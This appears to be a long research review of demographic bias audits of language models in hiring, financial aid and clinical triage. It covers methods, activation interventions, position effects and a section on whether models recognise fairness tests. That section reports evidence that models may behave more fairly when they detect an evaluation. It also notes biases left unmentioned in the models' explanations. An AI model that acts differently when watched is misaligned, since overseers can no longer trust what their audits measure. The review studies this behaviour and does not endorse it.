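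Five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had an unmentioned preference for names or other details associated with Black applicants. Most of these effects were about 3 to 5 points. The method discarded any bias that a model openly cited, so it cannot show what share of all biases go unmentioned. It also missed some hidden biases, detecting 85% of cases when the researchers instructed Gemma-3 27B to follow a secret bias.

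xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary hiring answers, compared with 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It sometimes noted that a name suggested an underrepresented minority. An employer who read Grok's explanations would know that it had detected race. But Grok sometimes described the information as irrelevant, so a mention does not prove that race affected the decision.

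### Can researchers remove the effect inside the model?

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal activity. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it through a series of layers. If race shifts these numbers in a consistent direction, researchers can find that direction and cancel the difference. Karvonen and Marks did this separately for race and gender, in four steps:

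1. They ran the model on short scenarios written by Tamkin and colleagues and calculated the average activation for each group, such as applicants with Black and White names.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each number in the result by its usual variation, a step called whitening, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gave them the direction u.
3. They measured the position of each group's average along u and took the midpoint, b.
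4. Whenever the model processed a new prompt, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction, at every layer and every position in the text.

If v is the original activation and ⟨v, u⟩ is its position along u, the change for one characteristic is:

new activation = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Suppose the average positions are 2 for Black names and 6 for White names, so the midpoint is 4. A résumé under Lakisha Washington's name might be at 2.5 and the same résumé under Emily Walsh's at 5.5. The intervention moves both to 4 and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks also tried setting the position to zero, but this made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

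The researchers could do this only with the four open models, whose internal activity is accessible. With the Meta description, the average racial gap fell from 11.6 points to less than 1 in Mistral and from 10.3 points to less than 1 in Gemma-3 12B. The intervention also reduced the racial gap when a college affiliation, instead of a name, suggested the applicant's race.

The directions came from short scenarios that didn't describe Meta, yet they cancelled most of the bias that appeared when the description was included. The models therefore seem to represent race and gender similarly in both kinds of prompt, and the employer's description probably changes how strongly that representation affects the decision. The result doesn't explain why the description has this effect.

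The intervention affected more than the racial gap. With the Meta prompt, Gemma-3 12B had accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants, but afterwards it accepted about 67% overall. Equalising the two groups would not alone push acceptance above both original rates, so the directions probably carried other information that mattered to the decision. Mistral's overall acceptance rate fell to 33%, close to its original rate for White applicants. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

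A simpler approach is to withhold the name from the model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese corporate setting and found that they favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any of them, but removing the name nearly eliminated it. Removing the name would be less effective for a résumé with many other clues to the applicant's gender.

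### Why did a later audit find so little?

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit published in July, tried to provoke bias in three current models. It made the candidates weaker, relaxed the prompt and added the kind of language about cultural fit real employers use. Racial and gender bias was very small and stayed small under all these conditions. The models favoured applicants who appeared more experienced, but most of that preference came from the way the résumés were built. The one open model also responded to a few explicit signals of minority status.

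The audit's positive control confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality, so they were not ignoring the résumés. The control does not show that the audit could have detected a name effect of two or three points. Testing that would require planting a disparity of that size between names.

The result is still evidence that making a prompt more realistic does not always bring bias back. Weakening the candidates should have made more of them borderline, so a stricter bar is not enough to produce a large name effect in every model. General language about cultural fit also differs from a long description of a famous company.

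Evidence from the Texas teaching applications similarly suggests that employer details don't always matter. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that modest advantages for women and minority applicants were already present when the school district was diverse, and persisted when researchers changed it to a predominantly White one.

Newer training could explain the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results, but the prompt probably matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 8.4 points in Karvonen and Marks's study, where the prompt described Meta's culture, but by only 0.37 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues, where the prompt gave a real firm's name, a job title and a location. The two studies used different candidates and jobs, and may have used different releases of the model. Even so, the comparison suggests that naming a real employer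 is not enough to produce a large gap.

The instructions against bias are another possible cause. All of Karvonen and Marks's prompts contained such an instruction, so their experiment cannot show whether drawing attention to discrimination made the models favour Black and female applicants more. Gao and colleagues used no such instruction, and nine of their newer models still favoured Black names, so the instruction isn't necessary for a bias in that direction, but it could make the bias larger. The relaxed prompt in *Minimal But Conditional* does not resolve this, because the models in that audit had so little bias under any condition.

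Finally, Karvonen and Marks used a small sample from a single field. With about 111 résumés, each in four versions, a 10-point racial gap amounts to a net difference of about 22 decisions under each instruction. Their error bars treat the results from the four instructions as independent, although the same résumés appear in all four, so the true margins could be up to twice as wide. A 10-point gap would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but Gemma-2's 2-point gap might not. They also tested the seven models on largely the same résumés, so agreement among the models is weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate studies would be.

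Karvonen and Marks published their code, data and prompts, so other researchers could run the Meta test on the models of late 2026. These researchers could test most of these explanations in one experiment if they included versions without the instructions against bias and versions with an irrelevant text as long as Meta's description.

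## Do minimal pairs hide effects that appear among varied applicants?

Identical applications under different names can hide a name effect when a model sees them side by side and can treat them equally. When models divide money among four people with the same story, most give everyone equal amounts. When the stories differ, the same models give some racial groups slightly more than others. But part of that difference may be noise, and a similar experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage found no name effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

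The problem mainly concerns matched sets, which put all versions of a résumé in one prompt. In most résumé tests, the model receives the two versions of a minimal pair in separate requests, so it can't compare them. If it instead receives Lakisha Washington's résumé with three exact copies under the names Emily Walsh, Maria Reyes and Young Kim, it has a pile no real recruiter would have, in which only the names differ.

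Field experiments on people have a similar problem. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that recipients can detect a study when researchers send them more than one message from an uncommon minority group, and detection makes discrimination look smaller than it is.

### How a mixed set isolates the name

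The applications in a mixed set differ, so one group could get better results because its applications were better. Researchers therefore rotate the names until each group has been paired with every application equally often. The layout below comes from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), a test in which models assess appeals for financial help. Each row is one prompt, and the model sees names instead of the group labels.

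| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

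Each group appears once with every story and once in every position. Suppose a model would award $3,400, $2,800, $2,200 and $1,600 for the four stories, but adds $90 for a White name and subtracts $30 for any other name. In the first prompt, the White claimant gets $3,490 and the Asian claimant $1,570, and almost all of the difference comes from the stories. Over the four prompts, White claimants average $2,590 and every other group averages $2,470. The effects of the stories cancel out, leaving a name effect of $120.

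This average would miss a name effect that helped with one story and hurt equally with another. It also depends on the rotation being exact, which it wasn't in Vohra and Ravikiran's side test of reworded instructions for rating single résumés. Under one rewording, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the schedule had paired Black names with weaker résumés, and the difference fell to 0.01 when they compared names on the same résumés.

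### Equal shares for identical stories

Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, asking for help with medical bills, rent or education, and used about 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content. The appeals give different causes for the person's trouble, such as a layoff or drinking. Lukk then added names associated with four racial groups and two genders. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked the appeals in a set, and divided $10,000 among the people in a set.

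| Dividing $10,000 | Matched sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that the median model split equally, race | 100% | 2% |
| Sets that the median model split equally, gender | 100% | 28% |
| Average racial gap | $36 | $121 |
| Average gender gap | $25 | $102 |

An equal share was $2,500 in the race sets, which had four people, and $5,000 in the gender sets, which had two. The racial gap in mixed sets was therefore about 5% of an equal share, and the gender gap about 2%. The cause of a person's trouble mattered more than race or gender. Models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause than to people who had brought it on themselves by an ordinary choice.

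The dollar gaps in the table don't show which group was favoured. Lukk took the absolute size of each model's gap before averaging, so gaps in favour of Black claimants and gaps in favour of White claimants both raise the average. Random variation raises it too, and matched sets have much less of it, because a model that always splits the money equally has a gap of exactly zero. If awards in the mixed sets varied by $500 for reasons unrelated to the name or the general appeal of the story, a model that ignored names would still show a racial gap of roughly $50 to $60 by chance, given 120 sets per model. The real increase is therefore probably smaller than the measured rise from $36 to $121.

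### A change of direction between rating and ranking

Lukk also found that the racial effect depended on the task, though its direction clearly reversed only for Asian names. When models rated appeals one at a time, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names, those with Hispanic names 0.06 higher and those with Asian names 0.05 higher. When models ranked appeals side by side, those with Asian names placed 0.067 positions below those with White names, equivalent to one Asian-named claimant in fifteen dropping a single place. Appeals with Hispanic names placed 0.044 positions lower, which was not quite significant, and Black names showed no effect.

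The models always rated appeals one at a time and always ranked them in sets, so the experiment cannot show whether the change came from ranking or from seeing competing appeals together.

Matched sets hid less of the effect in ranking than in dividing money. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the Asian penalty from Lukk's data and found it was 0.050 positions in matched sets and 0.075 in mixed ones. Lukk's ranking prompt did not allow ties, whereas a model dividing money can always choose equal shares. A matched set seems to hide a preference mainly when the model can treat everyone the same. Some models still gave tied ranks, which Lukk counted as invalid, in 6.8% of the matched race sets and 0.06% of the mixed sets.

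### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions with legal stakes. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they took 12 profiles without names from Morla and colleagues' collection and added the 40 names that Lukk had used. The models rated single applications, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four.

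The main analysis made four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's) for each of the three tasks in each of the three fields. None of these 36 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the rate of favourable answers was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for White names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

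Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that it is absent, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. They set the limits at the effect sizes Lukk found, 0.090 points for the advantage of Black names in rating and 0.067 positions for the penalty for Asian names in ranking. The next table shows which effects of that size the data rule out. The limits for lending and triage ratings follow from the reported estimates and standard errors.

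| Effect as large as Lukk's | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advantage of 0.090 points for Black names | Ruled out (at most 0.084) | Ruled out (at most 0.070) | Ruled out (at most 0.018) |
| Ranking penalty of 0.067 positions | Ruled out for Black names (at most 0.052) | Open | Open |

The first hiring sample of 150 mixed sets was too small for the ranking test, and Vohra and Ravikiran disclosed that they added another 600 after seeing the initial result. Across all 750 sets, the estimated effect of a Black name was 0.008 positions, close to zero.

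In lending and triage, the study could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found, because it could reliably detect only ranking effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively. In hiring, the equivalence test compared Black and White names, so it does not directly rule out Lukk's penalty, which was for Asian names. There may also be an effect on ratings, since Black names scored about 0.05 points higher in both hiring and lending, and both intervals excluded zero before the correction.

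Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They estimated the disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and the disparity of 0.25 at 0.19, but their estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 could have been due to chance. The disputed ranking effect falls in that smaller range, so the equivalence tests are the stronger evidence.

The planted disparities test the analysis, but they don't show that a model with a slight preference would change its ranking. Each mixed set contained applications from four levels of quality, and a small preference for a name won't change the order of two candidates when one is plainly better. Lukk chose stories that were closer to interchangeable, which gave a small preference more chances to change the order. The ranking instructions also differed, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

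They also gave Lukk's original appeals to their own five models. Asian names ranked 0.064 positions lower and Black names were rated 0.193 points higher. Both differences were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. These results are weak evidence that the reversal depends on something in the aid appeals.

### Do the models recognise a test?

Lukk suggests that models split money equally because they detect an audit and respond in a socially desirable way. To measure test recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. The answers depended heavily on how they asked:

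| Type of prompt | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness test in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Matched set, names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Matched set, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Mixed set, names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Mixed set, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The list of options evidently suggested the answer, because models chose "fairness test" slightly more often for the mixed sets that had no racial contrast. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem: questions that reveal test recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another. Answers to the open question are more informative here, and suggest that mixed sets usually conceal their purpose. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not have used that information when it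 ranked the applicants.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied how obvious it was that a model was being tested. They gave six open models sentences about people with features such as a moustache or long hair and measured the probability of "he", "she" and "they". The prompts differed in whether they mentioned gender and whether they gave an instruction or just an unfinished sentence to continue. Mentioning gender and giving an instruction both moved the models away from "he" and towards "they", and mentioning gender usually had the larger effect. When the researchers made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the measured bias shifted and sometimes reversed.

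Asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of any word changed the question as well as how obvious the test was. The models may simply have learned that text resembling a bias test tends to come with neutral answers, and Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models knew about the test.

*Value Leakage* (2026) provides more direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. It measured how far models' own values skewed their answers in a task involving donations. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias, but without the note, most models showed little or no sign of recognising a test. It would be useful to try the same note with a mixed set of résumés. If the note shrank a name effect while the applications stayed the same, recognition would be the likely cause.

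### Is there anything to rank?

A simpler explanation for equal treatment is that identical applications deserve it. Lukk considers this but points out that when matched appeals differed only in the cause of the person's trouble, the median model split the money equally in just 3% of sets. Lukk therefore regards equal splitting as specific to characteristics such as race and gender.

That comparison is not decisive, because the cause of someone's trouble can reasonably affect who gets help. Vohra and Ravikiran instead varied details that should not matter. Their models tied all the applicants in every matched set, whether the difference was race, a hobby or a neighbourhood, and never did so in the mixed sets. Special caution about race is therefore not needed to explain the ties. The models may still have tied applicants because they recognised a test, since they usually described the hobby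 sets as fairness tests too.

Results can depend on whether the prompt allows ties. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine open models pairs of résumés without names. One résumé in each pair had an extra section with clues to the applicant's ethnic background. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons. When it forbade them, the models mostly chose the résumé listed first.

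The forced choices also made some minority applicants appear to be selected only 39% as often as Anglo applicants, but that disparity disappeared when ties were allowed. When the models scored résumés separately, any common ethnic effect was below 0.13 points on a hundred-point scale. Allowing ties in a matched set can therefore hide a preference, but forbidding them can produce a disparity that is weak evidence of how the model would judge applicants.

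### Does comparison change the judgement?

The third explanation is that a model judges applicants differently when it compares them. The best evidence comes from *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026). Twenty-two models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, read a job description and a mixed set of two different CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. They chose the better candidate, then chose again with the names swapped.

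The 22 models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model significantly favoured women. Since each CV appeared under both a man's and a woman's name, changing the name from a man's to a woman's raised a CV's average chance of selection from 43.1% to 56.9%. When the same models rated each CV on its own from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no model showed a significant difference.

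Ranking by those separate scores would not produce such a large preference. A rough calculation suggests that always choosing the higher-rated CV would have favored women at most about 54% of the time. However, a ten-point scale may be too coarse to record a slight preference between two good CVs that a forced choice would reveal. Such near-ties were common because Rozado used closely matched CVs.

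Other studies of models as judges also find that choosing between two options can magnify small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored pairs of answers almost equally but still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, swayed about 35% of pairwise judgements but only 9% of separate scores. The models in these experiments judged written answers, not job applicants, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how large its effect is in hiring.

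*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a larger contrast in an older model, GPT-4. The model treated groups almost equally in the 70 yes-or-no decisions written by Tamkin and colleagues. But when it had to recommend one candidate for an executive job and another for a secretarial job, it more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job. The two tasks differed in more than comparison, because the second also ruled out an equal answer and invoked a stereotype about status.

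Comparing candidates directly doesn't always change the result. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, résumés with Chinese cultural clues ranked near the top and those with Indian or Malay clues near the bottom, both in direct comparisons and in separate scoring. When people judge candidates, comparison can even remove a bias. Harvard Kennedy School's *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* summarises an experiment in which participants acting as employers favoured men for a maths task when they assessed candidates separately. When they saw a man and a woman together, the gender gap disappeared and they chose by past performance.

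Identical content is enough to explain the ties in matched sets, though test recognition may also contribute. Neither explains Rozado's result, because the CVs differed and the gap appeared in only one of two tasks that used the same CVs and names. Comparison probably magnifies a slight preference when candidates are close and the model has to choose. That would also fit Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, which showed no detectable effect when quality varied and ties were possible, but no experiment has separately varied how close the candidates are and whether ties are allowed.

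### The advantage of being listed first

In Rozado's study, the order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured that position. In Vohra and Ravikiran's mixed sets, the first applicant gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

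A model that favors the first candidate may have no other preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presents evidence that when models are indifferent but have to choose, they pick whichever option is in a certain position, so averaging over both orders gives an even split. This would explain why position matters so much among similar CVs.

The size of the effect also depends on how the system collects an answer. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested models on general bias questions, including several models built to return a choice with probabilities instead of text. Swapping the order of two options changed between 0% and 73% of answers, depending on the model. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which used general tasks with up to 160 options, the preference for early options grew with the length of the list.

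Researchers can balance the order in which applicants appear, but an employer might list them alphabetically. If the model favors applicants near the top, Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington would both be at a disadvantage, and a test that swapped one name for the other in the same position would miss it. Because some surnames are more common in some ethnic groups, alphabetical order could also turn this position effect into a difference between groups. Shuffling the list several times and averaging the results would largely prevent this.

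## What happens with clinical and other case files?

A November 2026 audit of 17 models found little sign that a patient's name affects pain treatment. Other experiments have found larger effects for sex and for explicit labels such as "homeless". In two experiments, labels had the most influence when the symptoms were ambiguous, which fits the weighting formula, but neither experiment used names. A patient's sex is also sometimes a good reason for a different medical decision, a problem that résumé tests mostly avoid.

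### Short vignettes and real records

A clinical vignette is a short case description written for teaching or testing. One 31-word vignette about a broken thigh bone mentions a fall from a ladder, the swollen thigh, the X-ray result, the patient's moaning, the pulse and blood pressure, and the absence of drug allergies. Its author has already decided which facts matter. In contrast, a record from real care builds up as nurses, doctors and laboratories add to it. It can include old diagnoses and contradictory notes, and it can lack the fact needed to settle the question.

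A longer file may therefore contain weaker evidence. The 31 words leave little doubt about the injury, but many pages about a dizzy patient may not establish the cause.

Some researchers compromise by copying the age, complaint, vital signs and medicines from a real record into a template. The result still omits much of what a nurse would notice, such as how the patient looks, breathes and walks. If the hospital has removed the names to protect privacy, the researchers also have to invent new ones.

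### Pain treatment and the patient's name

American doctors have treated pain less fully in minority patients than in White patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether language models do the same, using 17 models that included members of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Some models ran with different settings, such as reasoning on or off, which made 24 configurations.

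The broken thigh bone was one of six cases that Young and Matthews drafted with Claude's help, without a clinician's review. Another 50 came from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinical expert. Each case appeared under eight identities, covering four racial groups and both sexes. The prompt either stated the identity, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", or implied it through a name. The six new cases used names such as Lakisha Washington and Emily Walsh. The Q-Pain cases used first names and kept the pronouns, so the patient's sex was still explicit.

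The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10. In the six new cases they also chose a type of painkiller, and in the Q-Pain cases they decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. Young and Matthews compared the answers for each identity with those for a White man with the same case.

In a pilot, the six cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two models repeated this number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. A copied number can't show bias, so Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour. No clear racial difference appeared after this change either. They didn't otherwise vary the amount of clinical detail.

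None of the 1,386 comparisons in the full panel remained significant after correction for all the tests. Six were significant under a less strict correction applied separately within each configuration. All six involved explicit labels and favoured Black patients. For example, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, it offered an opioid to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men.

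The evidence against an effect is strong for pain ratings but weaker for treatment. In the Q-Pain cases, equivalence tests ruled out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. In 238 comparisons of how often the models offered an opioid, the tests ruled out a difference of more than 10 percentage points 229 times, but a difference of more than 5 points only 170 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered an opioid 6.7 points less often under Black women's names than under White men's. That difference was not significant, but it is in the same direction as the human disparity. With the six new cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

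In all 50 Q-Pain cases, the expert recommended a low dose of an opioid, so the audit can't show whether a name matters when a doctor should refuse the drug. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases also offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for other groups to be offered one more often.

One apparent effect came from a single name. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, who were named Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Its average rating was 7.67 for Baker, 7.77 for Walsh, and between 7.73 and 7.83 for the other 14 names. The other groups' ratings were only 0.01 points higher than Walsh's. A study that used only Baker might have reported a bias against White men.

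The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. With explicit labels, the share of answers giving a White man the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Gemma 3 12B alone recommended the high dose in 6% of these answers when it ran in compressed form on a local computer, and in 31% when an online provider ran it at higher precision. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause.

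Real patient cases have produced a similar null result. According to Young and Matthews, a separate team led by Cameron Young tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 cases from hospital records, with every combination of race and sex. Neither attribute affected the pain ratings or opioid recommendations. Q-Pain's creators had found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The newer models' results on Q-Pain suggest that changes in the models, rather than fuller files, explain much of the difference, although the prompts and methods also changed.

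### Men and women in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, the same two researchers (Young and Matthews, 2026) found a clearer effect of sex in triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They built vignettes of 30 to 300 words from records of a Boston emergency department, including each patient's age, complaint, vital signs, history and medicines. The researchers added an invented first name to each vignette, then made a copy with the opposite gender and a new name associated with the same race. Five models assigned each version a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5.

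The table covers 9,346 pairs. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman received the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did. The last column shows this ratio converted to a net gap, where positive numbers mean a disadvantage to women.

| Model | Pairs with different levels | Pairs with different levels after removal of name, age and gender | Ratio, women to men | Net gap in points |
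|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

The net gaps for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance. Nemotron's ratio is close to 1, but the model changed so many answers that its net gap against men is about as large as Gemini's gap against women.

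Young and Matthews conclude that all five models responded to gender more than random variation would explain. The third column gives reason to doubt this for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. With the name, age and gender removed and the pronouns made neutral, the two versions of a pair should have been identical, but these models' answers still differed about as often as when gender differed, or more often. Most of their changed answers may therefore be noise. Gemini is the only model for which the researchers measured noise by repeating identical requests, and it was 0.4%.

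DeepSeek's gap against women is the strongest result in the audit, even though its answers changed no more often than they did for identical prompts. Noise does not explain the gap, since random changes should hurt men and women equally often. With the identifying details removed, DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.00.

The main experiment changed an explicit gender label along with the name, so it didn't isolate the effect of the name. In a follow-up with DeepSeek, changing only the gender word and pronouns produced a ratio of 1.57, while replacing the name with another from the same race and gender produced 1.02. The gender word clearly mattered, and a matching name may have strengthened its effect, but no experiment changed only the name's gender.

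For Gemini, all three follow-up conditions changed 18% to 19% of answers, more than swapping both name and gender had. The likely reason is that Young and Matthews sent the altered vignettes through a different online service and apparently compared the answers with those from the original service.

Unlike the triage audit, the pain audit found no consistent difference between men and women. This may be because the triage vignettes left more room for guessing. The models' first choice matched the hospital's triage level in only 35% to 44% of cases, whereas the clinical case explained at least 79% of the variation in each configuration's Q-Pain ratings. But the audits also used different models and questions, and the triage audit had no shorter and longer versions of its vignettes to test this explanation.

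### When should a patient's sex change the decision?

Suppose a 30-year-old arrives with sudden pain in the lower abdomen. A woman might have an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, so a model would be right to treat her case as more urgent than a man's. A negative pregnancy test would remove most of the reason for that difference. When an X-ray already shows a broken thigh bone, the patient's sex is a poor reason to expect less pain or offer a weaker drug.

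A difference by sex is justified only if sex is informative about something that matters to the decision and that the file leaves open. The believed group averages in the weighting formula can be accurate, and relying on them can be good medicine. A justified difference should shrink as test results arrive, so shrinking with more detail does not prove that the original difference was an error. A difference that persists after the relevant test is more suspicious.

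Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving out cases where sex obviously matters. Young and Matthews excluded pregnancies and did not swap gender in 22 other cases, such as testicular or ovarian complaints. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) uses a model trained to imitate human triage decisions. It treats gender as a non-clinical attribute and counts a different score for the same clinical picture as bias. That definition works for a broken bone, but in the abdominal pain case it would count a medically justified difference as bias.

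The chest-pain results are harder to classify as bias. In the triage audit, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man in 10. For Gemini, the ratio between these two counts was 4.83. Heart attacks are more common in men than in women of the same age, so the models could be reflecting a real difference in risk. But triage also has to account for the harm of missing a heart attack, and emergency staff have historically underestimated heart disease in women. A model could have learned that error from medical text.

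Gemini's results by age count somewhat against the innocent explanation. The difference in heart attack risk narrows in old age, but Gemini's ratio across all complaints was 0.91 among patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 among those aged 65 or over. The researchers did not report results by age for chest pain alone, so other complaints could explain the increase.

Patient outcomes could help settle the question, but the available ones are inconclusive. Among patients DeepSeek assigned to the same level, the hospital admitted men and women at rates that differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This might mean that the levels reflected real needs. But the staff who decided admissions could have been biased too, and a net change in about four pairs out of 100 would barely alter these rates.

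Race can also stop being informative once a diagnosis is known. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, so race might affect which test a doctor orders first. But one of the six new pain cases already stated that the patient had the disease, so race added no useful information. Removing that case did not change the pain audit's conclusions.

### Labels matter more when the diagnosis is unclear

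Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested a much wider set of labels in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half of the cases were real and half were synthetic. Each case's clinical details stayed the same under every background, so the experiment compared the effects of different labels but did not test whether the amount of detail mattered.

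The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as low-income. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment.

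These labels differ in medical relevance. Income may affect whether a patient can pay for a scan, but not whether the patient needs one. A doctor has reason to ask where a homeless patient will recover, but homelessness would not justify an invasive procedure. A list of differences between labels therefore mixes clear errors with decisions that might sometimes be defensible.

In a later experiment, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*) tested the effect of clearer clinical information. They wrote 100 synthetic cases and gave them to 12 models with either no description of the patient or one of 33. The models answered five yes-or-no questions, including whether to order a brain scan or refer the patient for mental health care.

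The largest differences were in mental health referrals for patients with ambiguous symptoms. The models referred Black transgender women 12.2 percentage points less often than the unlabelled patient, and homeless patients 7.7 points less often. The differences were smaller when the vignette contained clearer diagnostic information. This matches the study of school counselling cases, in which grades and attendance reduced the effect of labels more than vague descriptions did.

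The direction of the differences was less consistent. Omar and colleagues found more mental health assessments for homeless patients, whereas Tessler and colleagues found fewer referrals. The models in the dizziness study also recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients, although high-income patients had been more likely to get advanced scans in the earlier work. The complaints and models differed, so an effect measured for one complaint does not reliably predict the effect for another.

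McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast between clear and ambiguous cases in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote clear cases of anorexia and ambiguous versions, and stated the patient's race, gender, age, income, English ability and location at the start of each. Ten model configurations diagnosed anorexia in nearly every clear case, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients.

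The two versions differed in more than the amount of detail. In one ambiguous example, the patient "denies preoccupation with food or weight", which is evidence against anorexia. Nearly all the answers in the clear cases were also the same, so those cases could show almost no effect of the label. The experiment suggests that a label matters less when the evidence points to one diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a longer file would have the same effect.

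The size of the racial gap also needs checking, because ten configurations rarely agree as completely as they did here. No model diagnosed depression in any of the 720 answers about White women with ambiguous symptoms, which implies a rate of about 50% for White men. McCalla and colleagues report that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair. They have published the vignettes, so other researchers can check whether the wording was equally consistent across all the groups.

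| Study | Cue | Clinical detail | Did the amount or clarity of detail vary? | Could the attribute matter medically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Matthews, pain | Name or explicit label | Short vignettes | No, except for the pain rating in the pilot | Rarely, once the diagnosis is known |
| Young and Matthews, triage | Name and gender label together | 30 to 300 words from real records | No | Sometimes, as with chest pain |
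| Omar and colleagues | Explicit label | Real and synthetic emergency cases | No | For some labels and decisions |
| Tessler and colleagues | Explicit label | Synthetic dizziness cases | Yes, clearer or more ambiguous | For some labels and decisions |
| McCalla and colleagues | Explicit label | Short synthetic vignettes | Yes, in clarity | Possibly, since rates of illness differ between groups |

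### Credit, welfare and legal files

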